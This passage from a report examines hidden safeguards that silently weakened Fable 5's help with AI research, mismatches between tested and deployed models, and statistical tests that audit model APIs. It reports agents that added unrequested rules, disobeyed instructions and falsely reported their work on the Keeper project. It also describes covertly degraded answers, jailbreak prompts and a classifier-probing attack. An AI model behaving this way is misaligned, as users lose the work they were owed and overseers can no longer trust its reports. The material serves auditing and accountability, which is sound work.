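| Who answers a flagged request | Fable 5, less effectively | Opus 4.8 in the apps; on the API, nobody unless the developer has arranged a fallback |
| What the user learns | Nothing | The apps name the model that answered; the API gives a reason for the refusal |
| How Anthropic described the reach | About 0.03% of traffic; the vast majority of coding work unaffected | No estimate; the vast majority of AI development or research unaffected |
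| How Anthropic described the accuracy | Precision to improve after launch | Robustness and coverage came first, to allow a quicker launch; precision to improve |

In the changelog at the front of the card, Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version had described different safeguards. It kept a discussion of how the original safeguards might affect the model's welfare, but removed a footnote about the "alignment properties" of models with those safeguards, meaning how closely such models kept to their intended values. The footnote was in a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. Anthropic said the footnote was no longer relevant, but it would still have been useful to anyone trying to work out how the hidden changes affected the model.

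### Whether the limits were active

Anthropic wrote in the original card that it had "implemented" the interventions, which might have meant only that they were ready. The company later confirmed that it had used them, which it had little reason to admit if it wasn't true. In November Edwin Arbus, who works on Anthropic's communications, said that the company had secretly limited some AI research on Fable 5 for two days in June, and called this "a mistake", according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026).

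In its June statements to WIRED, Fortune and users, Anthropic did not say how many requests it had altered, which methods it had used or how much weaker the answers were. The exact date the alterations stopped is also unclear. Infobae gives 10 June as the date of withdrawal, but Anthropic had promised only that the visible version would arrive sometime that week.

Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. That left outside researchers about three days in all to compare answers from before and after the change. To attribute any difference to the safeguard, they would also have had to know which of their requests Anthropic had flagged.

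Before the model's release, METR studied its ability to do AI research, UK AISI tested its cyber skills, safeguards and alignment, and the company Andon Labs contributed to the alignment assessment. Selected customers also ran their own tests. In the card's general section on external testing, Anthropic (2026) wrote that evaluators received "different iterations" of the model, for example with or without the training that teaches it to avoid harm. It did not say there whether any of them received a version with the hidden limits switched on.

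The answer matters most for METR, because the limits targeted the ability it was testing. Anthropic cited METR's findings as consistent with its own view that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research and development. If METR had unknowingly tested a weakened version, its findings would have supported that view for the wrong reason. A test of what a model can do would normally use the version without safeguards, and Anthropic had one in Mythos 5. The general account of the testing is therefore incomplete, but this is not evidence that METR was misled.

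### Anthropic's reasons for hiding the limits

Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, said it made the safeguards invisible because people can probe visible ones. Suppose an engineer at a rival company asks for help with a training pipeline and sees a notice that a weaker model has answered. He can reword the request until the notice disappears. To stop him, the classifier has to catch many rewordings, and a classifier that broad will also catch harmless questions. If he can't tell when he has triggered the safeguard, Anthropic can use a narrower classifier. The company said that invisible safeguards had therefore let it release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

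The argument about probing is sound but limited. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites a method from UK AISI called boundary-point jailbreaking, which repeatedly changes a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. The method needs a clear signal at each step, and a slightly worse answer or code with a subtle mistake gives a much weaker signal.

The same post asks why Anthropic did not also hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where misuse could do more harm. The company could have let Fable 5 pretend to search for vulnerabilities and report only trivial ones. Anthropic's statement doesn't address this. If concern about probing decided the matter, it would seem to favour hiding the cyberattack safeguards too, although Anthropic may have had more time to make those classifiers robust.

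Readers of the post disagreed about how well secrecy would work against a determined rival. One thought Chinese developers would recognise the pattern of weakened answers within a few hours and could then treat those answers like refusals. Another replied that a rival who had never seen the model's full ability at AI research might have nothing to compare the answers with. That is a fair point, but a rival could still learn a good deal by wording the same task in several ways and comparing the results.

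Outsiders could not check the claim about false positives, because people whom Anthropic wrongly flagged would not have known to complain. Anthropic could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would have relied on its own view of what counted as frontier LLM development. That boundary is hard to draw because much AI safety research involves training models or examining their internals, and can look very similar to the work Anthropic wanted to limit.

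*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their work would trigger the limits and were very reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result. These were conversations with friends over a single day, so they do not show how common the reaction was. But they do show that the limits can deter researchers whose requests are never altered, an effect the 0.03% estimate leaves out.

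The visible version also had drawbacks. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported that Opus 4.8 had taken over while he was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the work was so good that he would have missed the switch without the notice. A narrower, invisible safeguard might not have affected a request like his. But because he saw the notice, he could report the mistake or take the question to another model.

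Secrecy would also have made it easier for Anthropic to widen the limits. If it had extended them from training pipelines to, say, all research on neural networks, users might have noticed that Claude had become worse at some tasks, but they could not have told whether the cause was a wider safeguard or an ordinary decline in quality. Anthropic's consumer terms would have allowed a broad reading. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes a clause that bans using the service to build competing products, which includes developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

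*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model to develop frontier models, whether it was worried about safety or competition, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Anthropic later ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, so Howard's complaint about unequal access still applies.

### The effect on independent benchmarks

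The 0.03% figure is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with building language models. The share could be far higher on a benchmark of AI research skill, which may consist largely of the kinds of task that Anthropic was limiting. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, ten of them about training models across many machines, and the model can complete 60% of each kind. If a hidden safeguard halved its success on those ten, the overall score would fall from 60% to 52.5%. The benchmark operator would have no way to know that the drop came from a company's decision rather than a lack of skill.

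Visible safeguards let the operator handle such cases separately. By default, Anthropic's API now blocks a flagged request and gives a reason. The operator can count the blocked tasks, leave them out, or report one score for the product as customers receive it and another for the tasks Fable 5 answered.

Hidden limits also make it hard for outsiders to challenge a developer's results. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards for some parts of the system card and Fable 5 with safeguards for others, and promised to say which it had used. Most outsiders had access only to Fable 5. If their scores on AI research tasks were lower than Anthropic's, the cause could be the hidden limits, different settings or a flaw in their test. Because Anthropic published the policy, outsiders could warn readers that their scores might be too low, but they couldn't correct for the effect.

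The error could be more serious in safety evaluations. Researchers test whether models can speed up AI research because very rapid progress could happen faster than people can control it. A hidden limit would make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than an unrestricted version that the developer might be using internally.

The invisible limits could also distort research on whether models deceive people of their own accord. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* observes that a model under these limits looks just like one that is secretly working against its user. A researcher who caught Fable 5 giving deliberately poor help might therefore report this as alarming behaviour by the model, even though Anthropic had caused it.

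### The complaints of November 2026

Five months later, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. According to MadRobot, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote in a 24 November post, which had nearly three million views, that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". He had built a tool called DoNotSabotage that sent such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

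The best-known technical evidence came from Astropulse, an artist who makes image-generation models. On 27 November he published pictures from two models he had trained on his own artwork. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini Neon produced clean images after 4,000. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), he said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it had described. He later added that removing Claude's changes from another project made it run 1.6 times faster.

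The pictures are consistent with either sabotage or ordinary bad engineering. Astropulse showed only one model from each assistant, so Neon may have chosen a better design or avoided a bug. To separate these explanations, someone would have to give both assistants the same instructions many times, and include tasks of similar difficulty unrelated to machine learning. If Claude did unusually badly only on the machine-learning tasks, the suspicion of sabotage would be much stronger, but the test wouldn't show whether the cause was in the weights or in something added on the server.

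Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, published more detailed evidence. He said Claude had secretly added rules to ignore members' preferences about skin tone, and had deliberately spoiled a model that estimated IQ. Freedom Bunker summarises the timeline that his engineer compiled from work logs, messages and code history:

- On 15 October, an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone.
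- On 20 October, the head of machine learning said to keep them all unless they reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents working for Claude had excluded ethnicity as a "protected trait" and then skin tone.
- On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, one of its agents deleted them, although another had said that a human should decide.
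- On 19 November, Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was included.

Keeper said about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. In nearly a quarter of these cases, the code discarded other traits as well. A member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences.

If the logs are accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and gave false reports of its work. That is serious for anyone who relies on Claude, but it is weak evidence of a hidden intervention by Anthropic. A matchmaking system has little to do with frontier LLM development, so the June safeguard would not obviously have applied. The rule also discarded preferences that mentioned features Keeper's model did not track, such as freckles, which suggests at least some simple overreach. Kozloski first asked Neon to check whether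 Claude had sabotaged the code, which was a leading question, and Neon also summarised the timeline.

Several users treated Claude's apologies as confessions. According to Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, Cmpnd founder Drew Breunig objected that the apologies prove nothing, because a model will usually apologise after a failed session even if its original decision was right.

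Arbus replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He said Anthropic did not degrade answers about AI research while serving them, except during Fable 5's first two days, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*. He attributed some of the reported behaviour to what he called overcaution, in which Claude may make up a rule for itself during a long task and keep following it when it no longer helps. He said Anthropic had seen this in Opus 5.5 and in its own work, including outside machine learning. Infobae reported that, while the company worked on a fix, users could ask Claude to review the rules it had made and remove those it no longer needed.

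This explanation fits the Keeper timeline quite well. A rule that nobody had requested appeared partway through the task, and other agents carried it forward. The explanation fits Astropulse's slow training less obviously. Kowalski (2026) suggests another ordinary cause in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*. He says that a later model, Mythos 5.2, gave up without running an experiment 63% of the time in Anthropic's own research tests.

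Arbus also acknowledged a newer restriction. Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 to perform close to the level of Opus 5.5 on LLM research, and said that ordinary coding was unaffected. This limit is not covert in the way the June limits were, because it is in the weights and the company has disclosed it. A benchmark operator who tests Fable 5.2 on AI research gets a fair measure of the public model. But users get no notice when the limit affects an answer, so they still can't tell whether it caused a poor result.

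Some of the suspicion in November went back to June. Arbus said that part of the criticism relied on the outdated Fable 5 system card. Anthropic asked affected users to send their session identifiers so it could check whether one of the withdrawn restrictions had contributed. Users cannot check this themselves because the necessary records are on Anthropic's servers.

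## Cases where the tested model was not the released model

Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 affected a model that customers were already using. In several other cases, outsiders published findings about one version of a system while the public used another, or the system changed while they were studying it.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores. They later renamed the site LMArena and then Arena.

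On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta reported in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the Arena, placing it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable model was different. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers discovered this in the fine print of the company's materials, where Meta described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

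Meta had disclosed the difference on the day of release, but so briefly that even people who follow the field closely overlooked it. Simon Willison told The Verge that the ranking had really impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He said the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

Three days after the release, the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's contests and added the downloadable Maverick to the site. The downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

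In the published contests, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The Arena's style control setting adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. With it on, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth, so those features probably explain only part of its success. The gap of 30 places exaggerates the difference between the two versions because, as The Decoder noted, the differences in score between models were often marginal.

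Meta's entry on the Arena had its own name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and nobody has suggested that other weights ran under that name. The answer to the third question, whether this was the deployed model, was no. Anyone with suitable hardware could run the released weights, so the Arena's operators were able to measure the difference between the two models within a week.

A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In a January 2026 Financial Times interview quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If he is right, other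 benchmarks besides the Arena were affected.

### The 27 private variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased variants tested on the Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased variants from Meta (43 including those on the separate vision ranking) and ten from Google. Providers did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could release whichever did best.

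Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a provider tests $N$ variants and the votes give them the estimated scores $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$. If the provider keeps only the highest, then

$$\hat\beta_{\text{best}} = \max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_{\text{best}}] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

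The same thing happens with dice, where one die averages 3.5 but the higher of two averages about 4.5. To see the effect on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators they were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error on those two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that discards the lower score is exploiting that noise. Arena's better argument was that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually reduces the effect of a lucky early score. It calculated that a provider that tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would then shrink towards zero.

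Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operators objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ in skill, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The operators have the better case on the size of the advantage from luck alone.

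New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a variant that really suits the Arena's voters. The operators see nothing wrong with this because, in their view, the site helps providers find their best models. That defence works only if the provider then releases the model that won. Willison quotes the operators as saying they publish scores only for models the provider releases publicly, yet the experimental Maverick had just spent several days in second place. He was also disappointed that they did not address the paper's main complaint, that providers could quietly withdraw variants that scored badly.

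The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, called it an unstated policy open to a few favoured companies. The operators answered that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, that they had tested nine variants for Cohere, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had announced that it would test unreleased models and share the results privately with their providers. But the operators promised only after the dispute to state explicitly that a provider could test several variants. A later copy of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes that statement.

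Arena's rules are now stricter. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a provider to confirm in writing that a model submitted before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the released model turns out to differ, Arena removes the score until it has retested the model. The policy makes a false statement riskier, but for a closed model someone still has to detect the difference through the public API.

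### Early versions of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found the early versions ineffective at this. However, the team could not fine-tune them and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

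The evaluators knew they did not have the final version, and OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card. The company added that the final version had improved in ways relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. Readers could therefore see that the released model might be more dangerous than the evaluators' results implied. They couldn't tell how much more without a new test of the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged was still to come.

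The tested model also differed from the released one in this case, but nobody had to uncover the difference. Such differences are hard to avoid when evaluators start early enough to influence a release.

### The preview of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a nonprofit unconnected with the Alignment Research Center, to test its new reasoning model, o3. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% with limited computing power and 87.5% with far more. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates the cost at $200 per puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher one.

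OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the one tested in December. ARC Prize added a notice to its original post the same day and published new results within a week. On the same set of 100 puzzles, the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize received no answer to seven of the puzzles at medium and counted them as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

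At the high setting, the released model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) warns against using this figure, even though it looks close to the preview's performance, because the answers that came back first were more often correct. The unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models failed at lower settings.

OpenAI gave ARC Prize several differences that could explain the drop:

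- The released o3 was a different model, which could also process images.
- OpenAI had tuned it for chat and use in products.
- Users could not get as much computing per question as the preview had used.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not directly trained the released model on it.

The change in computing alone was large. The released model cost $2.52 per puzzle at its medium setting on a harder successor to the benchmark, compared with an estimated $200 for the preview's cheaper run on the original. Several things changed at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. This case fails both the second and third questions, because the settings differed and the tested model was not the deployed one.

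In December, there was no released o3 for the preview to differ from. The mismatch arose four months later, when OpenAI released a different model under the same name. Until then, the preview's scores were the only evidence of what o3 would be able to do.

### Facebook's news feed during the 2020 election

The fourth case concerns a social media algorithm, but the academics who studied it depended on the company in much the same way. Meta worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, Guess and colleagues compared Facebook users who saw the newest posts first with a control group who kept the ordinary news feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. They reported in *Science* that the ordinary feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than the newest-first feed.

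The academics had unusually strong rights. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they wrote. But Meta still controlled the feed. University College Dublin describes 63 temporary "break glass" changes that Meta made from around the start of November 2020, intended to make untrustworthy election news less visible. The experiment was still running, so its control condition changed partway through.

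Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues raised this problem in *Science* in 2024, after examining a separate dataset that Meta had provided. They found that users saw more trustworthy news, relative to untrustworthy news, during the period of the changes. The experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds people saw in those months, but it is a poor guide to Facebook's normal feed, because the emergency measures probably made the feed look better than usual.

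Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it did during the study. The company and its academic partners also said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. That reply addresses interference in the writing, but the critics were worried about interference with what was being measured. *Science* did not consider a correction necessary, but its editors wanted people who cited the paper before the next election to know about the problem.

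The control group received the same ordinary feed as the public, so the study would have passed the third and fourth questions. It failed the second because the settings changed. An AI researcher who runs an experiment on a live model over several weeks faces the same risk, even if she gets the same model as every other customer.

### Requests for GPT-5.3-Codex that went to GPT-5.2

In the four cases above, the mismatch affected a whole study. A provider can also switch models for individual requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. On 12 February 2026, a paying user complained on Hacker News that the model had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging in OpenAI's Codex software and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model that had answered. The complaint, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), is one person's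 unverified report.

OpenAI confirms in its documentation, *Cyber Safety*, that GPT-5.2 may answer instead if automated systems suspect that a request is related to cyberattacks. The company warns that this can happen to legitimate security work and expects it to affect a very small share of traffic. The evidence that users initially got no notice is less direct. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes what appears to be a company message about plans to add notifications "to make users aware that they are being rerouted". If the message is genuine, at least some parts of the product did not yet notify users of rerouting.

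Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that a notice had appeared in the product by April, and that repeated flags could cause OpenAI to reroute every request from an account until the user went through a verification programme or the restriction lapsed. A security researcher with a flagged account could then get GPT-5.2's answers even to questions unrelated to security. That researcher's access failed the first question, because the weights were not those of the named model, and the fourth, because other customers still got GPT-5.3-Codex.

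This substitution was easier to detect than Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, because OpenAI's software recorded which model had answered. Researchers who saved the logs could later discard the affected answers, if they trusted that label.

Providers also reroute requests for practical reasons. During an outage on 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it was automatically rerouting traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it offers to programmers through its own service. GitHub did not name the destination in the update. A researcher's results could change if the requests went to a different model, but not if they went to another server running the same model. Someone running a benchmark that afternoon would have had to check GitHub's status page to learn of the rerouting.

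### What the cases reveal about intent

Most of these mismatches have ordinary explanations. Meta altered Facebook's feed to limit untrustworthy news around an election. OpenAI kept developing GPT-4 and o3 after outsiders tested them, and it diverted Codex requests to prevent misuse. The Llama 4 case comes closest to deliberate manipulation, because Meta advertised a ranking that the released model could not match. The likely motive was commercial. None of these cases provides evidence that a developer secretly altered a model to fool people testing its safety.

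But outsiders learned of nearly all these mismatches from something the company had published, confirmed or recorded. A company that wanted to hide a change would try not to leave such evidence. Suppose there were 40 mismatches, developers disclosed 20, and outsiders discovered one in ten of the rest. The public would know of 22 cases, 20 of them disclosed, and might conclude that developers almost always disclose mismatches, even though they had disclosed only half.

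Outsiders can detect a changed model more easily when they have a genuine reference to compare it with. The Arena's operators could test the downloadable Maverick, and Wang and colleagues could check OpenRouter's endpoints against public templates. Researchers rarely have such a reference for a closed model, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that secret changes are rare.

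## Statistical tests that compare an API with a reference model

For any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, a researcher can run the genuine version on her own machine and use it as the reference model. To check a company that serves the model, she sends the same prompts to her copy and to the company's API and compares the answers.

The API's answers will differ from the reference model's even if the company is honest, because models pick their words partly at random. The researcher has to test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

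### False alarms and power

Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the API gives it. The two hypotheses are

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad\qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

The tester starts by assuming the null hypothesis, $H_0$, and rejects it only if the answers would be very unlikely under it. The false-alarm rate is the chance that she rejects $H_0$ when the provider is honest, and the power is the chance that she rejects it when the provider has altered the model.

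Suppose the genuine model answers a certain prompt with "yes" half the time, and an altered model does so 60% of the time. A researcher sends the prompt to the API 194 times. The genuine model would return 97 yeses on average, and between 84 and 110 about 95% of the time. If she raises the alarm for any count outside that range, her false-alarm rate is about 5%. The altered model would return about 116 yeses on average and exceed 110 about 80% of the time, so the test has about 80% power.

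The number comes from a standard formula, in which $p_0$ is the honest rate and $p_1$ the altered one:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Because the gap between the rates is squared, small alterations take far more samples to detect. If the provider alters only one request in ten, at random, the yeses rise from 50% to 51%. The gap is then a tenth as large, so the researcher needs about a hundred times as many samples, or 19,600. If the provider alters one request in a hundred, she needs nearly two million.

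A 5% threshold would wrongly flag about one honest provider in 20, so anyone who surveys many providers needs a stricter one. Testing a single word also ignores most of an answer that may be hundreds of words long. Practical tests therefore use whole answers to many prompts.

### Model Equality Testing

Most later tests have framed the problem as Gao, Liang and Guestrin did in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test needs only the text of the answers. They asked each model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. They collected ten continuations of each passage from the reference model and ten from the service under test, making 250 from each.

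Next they compared the answers in pairs. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, they counted the positions where both have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

"The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down" match in three positions out of four. If the two sources are the same model, an answer from one should match answers from the other as often as it matches answers from its own source. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold:

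$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

The first term is the average number of matches between two reference answers, the second is the average between two API answers, and the third uses the average between one of each. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 10. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. For identical models it would be zero, apart from sampling noise. To measure the noise, the tester repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference model and calculates the MMD between them. She flags the API if the MMD between its answers and the reference answers is larger than 95% of these values.

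Counting matching positions lets the test work with few samples, although two different models could in principle have an MMD of zero. A test that counted only identical answers could in theory detect any difference, but it would need an enormous number of samples because two 50-token answers are hardly ever identical.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on Mistral and Llama models that they had altered themselves. The alterations included quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer digits, and a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text later. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power across these alterations was 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from weights rounded to 16 bits, a mild change that many people consider acceptable.

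The test also detected ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. It did so even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on one subject had measurably changed the model's output on another. In a comparison of 13 different models, the test distinguished every pair in every trial, except for some pairs of Llama models, where its power fell to about 75%. The main experiments did not include hidden prompts.

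They then surveyed 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. To guard against false alarms, they set the false-alarm rate at 1% and repeated the test ten times. An endpoint failed only if it differed from the genuine weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision in at least half of the tests. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

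A failure on this test does not mean that the answers are worse. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. A pass is not proof of full precision either. Together AI passed every test, though it had disclosed that it used quantisation, perhaps on other models. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.)

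*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from the same test with similar prompts. For smaller models quantised to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version. For a larger model, power fell to about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version.

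### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt many times. A provider could recognise this unusual pattern and respond with the genuine model. The Rank-Based Uniformity Test, from Zhu and colleagues, sends each prompt to the API only once and can use ordinary questions. The researcher repeats the prompts on their own machine, where doing so costs little and the provider cannot see it.

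The researchers sent 100 prompts to the API and collected 100 answers to each from the reference model. They ranked each token in every answer by how likely the reference model considered it, with rank 1 for the most likely token. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For example, an answer whose three tokens rank 1, 1 and 4 scores about 0.46, and one whose tokens all rank 1 scores zero.

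They then worked out where the API's answer fell among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If it scored higher than 63 of them, its relative rank $r$ was 0.63. (They broke ties at random.) If the API runs the genuine model, its answers are equally likely to land anywhere, so the 100 relative ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. An altered model might produce too many high values, because the reference model would seldom have chosen its words. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

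$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest relative rank. With 100 prompts, the formula compares the sorted ranks with 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The tester flags the API if a total this large would occur less than 5% of the time with an honest provider.

Zhu and colleagues tried the rank test on a wide range of alterations. Because a provider might alter only some answers, they varied the altered share from none to all and averaged the test's power. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits, but only between 0.05 and 0.13 at 8 bits, which is close to useless. For hidden system prompts that told a model to drop its restrictions, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Model Equality Testing averaged between 0.75 and 0.82 on the same prompts with the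 same number of API requests. The rank test also did better than Model Equality Testing on adapters that the group had trained and on complete replacement by another model.

The hidden prompts in these experiments were well-known jailbreaks that change how a model responds on every subject. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the tests would detect a single added sentence that makes answers on one subject slightly less helpful.

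### Why honest providers differ

Zhu and colleagues checked commercial services including Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B. Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. Model Equality Testing flagged it so often because Hugging Face's software dropped the space at the start of each answer, which pushed every later character out of position. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

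They also ran the same weights on two types of Nvidia chip, a difference that wouldn't matter to a customer, and tested one against the other. The rank test should have raised the alarm 5% of the time, but did so 6% to 9% of the time across the three models. Model Equality Testing raised it 8% to 14% of the time.

Hardware matters because computers round numbers at each step, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders. A busy server also processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores depending on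 who else is using the service.

A tiny change in token scores usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and everything after that point may come out differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services, with instructions to always choose the top-scoring token to remove deliberate randomness. None of the services' answers exactly matched those from a local copy. A test that required identical text would therefore fail every service they tested, and methods that re-run a computation as proof have to allow for these differences.

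Providers also choose different defaults, often without documenting them. They may set a different temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, discourage repetition or add a short system prompt. Whether a test should react to such choices depends on what the researcher wants to know. Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test detects a wrong temperature. This helps a researcher who needs the settings to be the same, but it is a false alarm for one who wants to know only whether the weights are genuine.

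### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues tried to separate these honest differences from fraud in *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies. Their test looks for providers that send a share of requests to a cheaper model. It relies on the fact that an unusual temperature or default prompt makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model adds a few answers that are much more surprising than the rest.

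The tester sends, say, 200 different prompts and runs each answer through her own copy of the genuine model. For the token at position $t$, she calculates the surprisal $s_t$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gave it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. She compares this with the average surprisal $H_t$ that the model's own choices would have at that point, and adds up the differences over the answer:

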